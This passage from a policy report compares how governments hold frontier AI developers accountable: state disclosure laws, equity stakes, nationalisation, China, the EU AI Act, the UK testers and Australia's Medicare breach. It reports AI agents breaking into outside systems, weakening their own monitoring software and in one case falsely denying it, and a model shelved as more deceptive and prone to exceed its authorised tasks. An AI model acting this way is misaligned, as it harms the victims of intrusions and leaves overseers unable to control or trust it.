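State laws require large developers to disclose information, with penalties for violations, but do not let officials approve a model before release. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law, which takes effect in January and resembles the one California passed in 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
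| Strictest duties apply to | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Must report a critical safety incident within | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

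Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The law will make these audits mandatory, whereas a company can abandon its audit under the White House accord without breaking any law.

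The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: someone is hurt because of unauthorised access to a model's weights; a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, leads to harm; the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt; or a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into a company's database and copied its files, but injured nobody, might fit none of these.

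California's law also makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. This gives companies, which write their own frameworks, a reason to promise less. A vague framework is hard to break, though customers and journalists can at least compare it with those of competitors.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The money alone would not change a decision about a major product, though a fine could embarrass a company and a lawsuit could reveal internal documents. The laws might not last in their present form either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

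### Who knew, who decided and who could impose a penalty

OpenAI's disclosures are a useful test of these arrangements. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One was a break-in at an Australian government data portal. On October 20 it described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them, and one agent then falsely denied doing it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

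OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. But the public cannot tell how many cases it left out, or whether a competitor with fewer published cases has better agents or just discloses less. The two monitoring cases come closest to California's category of deceptive models, although the state would have to show that they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The main federal hacking law also fits poorly, because it generally requires intent and OpenAI had not told its agents to break in anywhere. A victim could sue the company for negligence, but only after finding out what had happened.

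In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

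This is strong evidence that a company can put safety ahead of a launch date without a government order. Delaying a product costs money, and OpenAI faces serious competition. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If its executives had released the model anyway, officials might not have learned about the test results unless OpenAI or one of its employees had told them.

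METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got much closer access to one company, Anthropic, which gave it internal data on how quickly its models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

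Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race is one of the dangers such an assessment is meant to warn about, but redaction also lets the company decide what the public sees of a report on itself. A government inspector could read the same evidence in confidence. California's law applies a milder version of this idea to the documents it requires. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

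METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have helped prompt the disclosure, though Anthropic could already have been planning it.

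| Case | Who knew at first | Who decided | Who could impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's weak safeguard | Amazon's researchers, then the government | Commerce Department | Commerce, if Anthropic had disobeyed |
| OpenAI's misbehaving agents | OpenAI, and victims who noticed | OpenAI | A court, if a victim sued; California, if the case met its definition |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | OpenAI | OpenAI | California, if a release had broken the company's published framework |
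| Anthropic's faster research | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic | Securities regulators and investors, if its filing had been misleading |

In three of the four cases the company had the information first and made the decision itself. METR had expertise and access but no power to penalise anyone, and it depended on Anthropic's permission to do the work. Securities law has much larger penalties than the state AI laws, but it protects investors. A company can accurately describe a danger the public faces in a filing without doing anything to reduce it. The Commerce Department came closest to holding a company accountable in Bovens's sense, but it did not have to explain its own decision publicly.

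### Why a small stake brings little control

A government can also gain influence over companies it does not fund by owning part of them. Trump has talked about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly proposed 5%. Supporters of a public stake can cite Mazzucato's argument that the public should get a share of the profits.

A stake of that size would do this reasonably well. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, and the government would receive $500 million of every $10 billion paid in dividends. But if its shares carried ordinary voting rights, the government would have only 5% of the votes. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers. They do not normally vote on whether to train a model, what tests it must pass or when to release it, so even a much larger shareholder could not make those decisions directly.

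The government's stake in the chip maker Intel came with even less influence. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company, mostly using grants that Congress had already provided for. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The stake gives the government a claim on Intel's profits but almost none of the five decision rights.

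Special terms can give an owner far more power than the size of its stake suggests. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government bought no ordinary stake but received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025, but it can appoint and remove the company's directors. A government that wanted to inspect models or delay releases could ask for those specific rights, with or without shares.

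A 5% stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might carry an unusual right to sue. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2% of such a company can sue if the directors fail to do so. But directors have wide discretion over that balance, so a court would probably step in only in an extreme case.

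Owning shares could also make the government a worse regulator. Withdrawing a model or fining its developer might reduce the value of the public's investment, so officials might be tempted to treat that company more gently than its rivals. This matters more for AI than for steel because the federal government is also deciding who may release a new model and when.

### Nationalisation

In October 2026, Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called for the government to nationalise AI companies. Full ownership would give officials all five decision rights. They could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and would not have to rely on OpenAI to shelve a model that failed its tests. Nationalisation would also remove the pressure to please shareholders, which regulation leaves in place.

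Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at R Street, argues against government control. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) sets out the underlying principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a convincing case that they will cause serious harm. Officials who must approve each step tend to notice the harm a new product might do and overlook the benefits of products that nobody gets to build.

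Thierer's principle is a good argument against nationalising a company for what its models might someday do. It is less persuasive about agents that have already broken into other people's systems, because those people never agreed to take part in the experiment. But that harm justifies inspection, reporting and liability before it justifies public ownership. The events of June also count against Ackerman's proposal. Officials withdrew a widely used product without publishing their reasons, then kept their review framework secret. Nationalisation would give the same officials much more power and leave no private developer to contradict them.

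A president acting alone could not easily nationalise the companies. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do it without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, so Congress would have to provide the money to buy out the shareholders.

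## Governments outside the United States

Most governments have no frontier AI company to license, fund or buy. Nearly all developers of the strongest models are American or Chinese, so other countries have to build weaker models of their own, buy foreign ones or try to regulate companies abroad. They may also divide their research money differently from the United States.

### Who does publicly funded research

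International statistics usually report who paid for research and who did it, but not how much each funder gave to each performer. *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development*, a table from Germany's research ministry (BMFTR), shows that government paid for 29.8% of all R&D in the country in 2023, companies for 62.6%, and other domestic and foreign sources for the rest. Companies did 68.5% of the work, universities 17.4%, public laboratories 11.7% and non-profits 2.3%.

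These totals limit how much of the government's money firms could have received. Half of that money would be 14.9% of all German R&D. In that case, other funders would have had to pay for 53% of the research at universities, public laboratories and non-profits, which is very unlikely because those organisations depend mainly on public money. The table includes the same calculation for Belgium and for West Germany in 1981, using an earlier edition of the German table, DZHW's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development*.

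| | Germany, 2023 | Belgium, 2019 | West Germany, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share of all R&D funding | 29.8% | 17.8% | 41.8% |
| Firms' share of all R&D work | 68.5% | 73.7% | 69.0% |
| Share of research outside firms that other funders would have to pay for if firms got half the government's money | 53% | 66% | 33% |

In 1981 West German firms did 69% of the country's R&D, but non-government funders supplied only 58.2% of the money. The government must have paid the difference, so at least 26% of its R&D money went to firms. The 2023 figures no longer imply any minimum, which is consistent with a decline in that share like the one in the United States.

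American businesses reported doing 19% of federally funded R&D in 2023. German firms would have the same share of their government's R&D money if non-government funders paid for about 23% of the research done outside firms, which is plausible. The United States may be fairly typical by this measure, and firms don't seem to get most of the government's research money in any of the three countries. The United States differs most clearly in its defence budget, which supplies four-fifths of the federal R&D money its firms receive.

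Closer comparisons are risky because definitions differ. The OECD counts general university funds as government money, according to AllThatStats. The American figure covers only federal money, while the German one includes the states. According to the OECD's *Government financed BERD, % of GDP*, its measure of government funding for business research includes grants and procurement contracts but leaves out tax incentives, repayable loans and equity. A country that supports company research mainly through tax relief will therefore seem to give firms very little. It also has little say over the research, since a firm that claims a tax credit has usually chosen the project itself.

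Government laboratories have done a larger share of R&D in some other countries than in the United States. According to the National Science Foundation's *R&D expenditures for selected countries, by performing sector*, which covers 2004 to 2006, they did 11% of R&D in the United States, 17% in France, 22% in China and 26% in Russia. These figures are weak evidence about AI today because they are old and include research that companies paid for.

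### China's laboratories and companies

China has state-backed AI laboratories, but private companies make its strongest models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government helped set up in 2018, announced Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest models of its time. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led that work, also helped found Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The academy supplied private companies with research and trained staff, as American universities did for OpenAI and Google.

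MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. In June 2026, five of the top 13 models were Chinese, all from companies the state does not own. The highest, Qwen3.7 Max from the online retailer and cloud provider Alibaba, scored 56.6, against 61.4 for the leading American model. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, was not in the top 13 but released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October.

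The Chinese state can steer these companies without owning them. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

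This gives officials a right over release that American officials lack, but the tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not necessarily apply to an agent that escaped during an internal test.

Chinese officials also have less formal ways to influence a company. In 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, days before it was due, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators. The next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. State investors have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The ByteDance stake came with the right to appoint a director, unlike the US government's much larger stake in Intel.

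These cases are good evidence that the state can punish or restrain a private developer, but weaker evidence that officials choose what its engineers build. A company may also act on what it expects officials to want, in which case outsiders would find no order.

### Who supplies China's military

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines who wins the Chinese military's AI contracts. It draws on 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. The report sorts the 338 that won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", mostly younger companies with no declared state ownership.

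Whether private companies appear to have become the Chinese military's main suppliers depends on the measure. Close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, but 11 of the 15 with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or defence research institutions. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts and that state conglomerates still led by contract value.

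If each notice names one winner, 1,222 organisations won one contract each and the other 338 won the remaining 1,635. Nontraditional vendors among those 338 would have won about 47% of the 1,635 contracts, or roughly three each, compared with about ten each for the state enterprises and research institutions. The study did not classify the one-time winners, who could shift the balance either way. It also omits secret contracts, which probably favour established state suppliers.

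Universities also take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for AI-related defence systems in 2023 and 2024, including one for a maritime targeting network, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the Chinese military's requests for proposals were unusually explicit about sensitive needs, such as tools for recovering deleted data and detecting deepfakes. This was probably meant to attract commercial companies that do not already know the military's needs, according to the report.

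### Models that public institutions train

Some public institutions have trained language models themselves. In Switzerland, the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has released several generations of Falcon models since 2023.

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × its parameters × the units of text ("tokens") it learns from. For Apertus, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 trillion trillion. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the actual figure as 6.74 trillion trillion, which the table uses. For the other models, the table applies the formula to data that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM* for governments deciding whether to build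 a language model.

| Model | Trained by | Parameters | Nvidia chips used | Training operations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | Up to 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute | 34 billion | 4,096 | 3.7 |
| Llama-SEA-LION | AI Singapore, starting from Meta's Llama | 70 billion | 192 | 0.08, on top of Meta's training |
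| Llama 3, for comparison | Meta | 405 billion | 16,000 | 38 |

Apertus used less than a fifth of the computing that Meta used for its model released a year earlier, in 2024. The gap in hardware is even larger. Alps, the computer that trained Apertus, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, which provide well under 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI.

The first Apertus also performed worse than the best private models. The Decoder found it generally behind leading open-weight models, and Heise's *Apertus tested* concluded that it could not compete with the state of the art. Ibrahim's *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (2026) reported more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that still made it hard for the model to compete. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 16 on the Intelligence Index, according to Aigazine's *Falcon-H1R-7B scores 16 on Intelligence Index among 7B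 models*, while the leaders scored about 61 in June 2026. That comparison exaggerates the gap between the organisations, because Falcon-H1R is deliberately small and the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

When the Swiss developers of Apertus released version 1.5 in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search parliamentary transcripts. For jobs like these, being able to inspect the training data and run the model on a local machine may matter more than a higher score.

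The Swiss still relied on private suppliers despite public ownership. HPE, an American company, built Alps, and the team adapted Nvidia's training software. When an Nvidia driver failed to move cached files out of the chips' memory, the engineers found a workaround but needed Nvidia to fix the cause. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls technical support from HPE and Nvidia "instrumental" to the project. The United Arab Emirates also depends on the American government, which has required licences to export advanced AI chips there since 2023 and can therefore slow a foreign model that it neither funds nor regulates.

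Singapore's programme added Southeast Asian languages to a model that Meta had already trained. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 6 million for Apertus. Singapore can keep the model it has, but its next one may depend on whether a foreign company releases a better model to build on.

Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Swiss and Singaporean models, argue that owning a model protects a government if a supplier raises its price or suspends the service. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports their argument, since an American order about foreign users cut off customers everywhere. But their definition of "building" includes work by private companies over which a government has enough influence, so a list of countries that "build" AI does not show how many train models with public staff.

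### The European Union's powers

The European Union regulates foreign developers that sell there. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. Apertus took fewer than that, and Llama 3 took far more.

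Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information from a provider
- test a model itself or appoint experts to do it
- order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

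The maximum EU fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. The EU also comes closer to having a right to inspect than any American agency does under the voluntary framework for testing models before release.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches affected anyone in the EU.

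On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The companies may have a serious defence, because the act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the act covered such incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is easier to make if the tested model was already on sale in Europe, because its provider then had continuing duties to manage its risks, and much harder if the company had not released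 the model anywhere.

The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, where a regulator would mostly slow down useful work. But an agent that reaches the internet can harm people outside the company even before it goes on sale. If the exemption covers tests of such agents, the EU's powers begin only after some of the most dangerous work is over.

### Britain's public testers

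Britain has concentrated on finding out what AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, employs its own technical staff and tests models from the leading companies, sometimes before release. It began without statutory powers and relies on the companies agreeing to give it access.

On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The models worked without human help, but OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' abilities than of how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed.

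In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the institute makes the British government a better-informed principal without giving it the formal right to decide. Its findings can still matter, because ministers can warn hospitals and banks, and a company may not want to release a model after a public body has described a serious danger. But OpenAI could ignore the institute's advice, and a company unhappy with its reports could stop cooperating. The EU has the formal right to decide, but it is poorly informed if its officials cannot judge what a company tells them.

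### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia had neither a strong legal claim to information nor early access. Lu and colleagues mention that it had a 12-month agreement with OpenAI for AI services, but the agent that broke into its health statistics portal was an internal OpenAI agent that Australia had not bought.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

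| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Agency staff saw the email during a daily check, about 36 hours later |
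| September 15 | They confirmed that the vulnerability was real |
| About September 19 | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The government announced the breach later in September. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticized the company's response.

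The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of them passed before OpenAI sent its email. The government's own delay of about nine days was much shorter but still serious, because an intruder could have done a lot in that time while the officials responsible for a national response had not yet heard the news.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also found that the government's procedures suited deliberate cyberattacks and did not recognise a new kind of incident. The review acknowledged that developers know most about how their models behave, so Australia still has to rely on them for much of its information.

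The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to encourage AI companies to do research in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. That could work, since a company with staff and investments in a country has more to lose there, but it could also make ministers reluctant to penalise an employer they had worked to attract.

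The Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Under the country's existing offence for foreign bribery, a company can be guilty if it lacked adequate procedures to stop its people paying bribes, even if its managers did not know about them. With a similar offence for AI agents, prosecutors would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. Legislators would need to define adequate procedures for AI agents while developers are still finding new ways they can fail. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", and legislation could follow in 2027.

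A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to send the email by about August 15, almost four weeks before it did. But OpenAI's own monitoring seems to have missed the breach for most of the previous eight weeks, and the company could not have reported it during that time.
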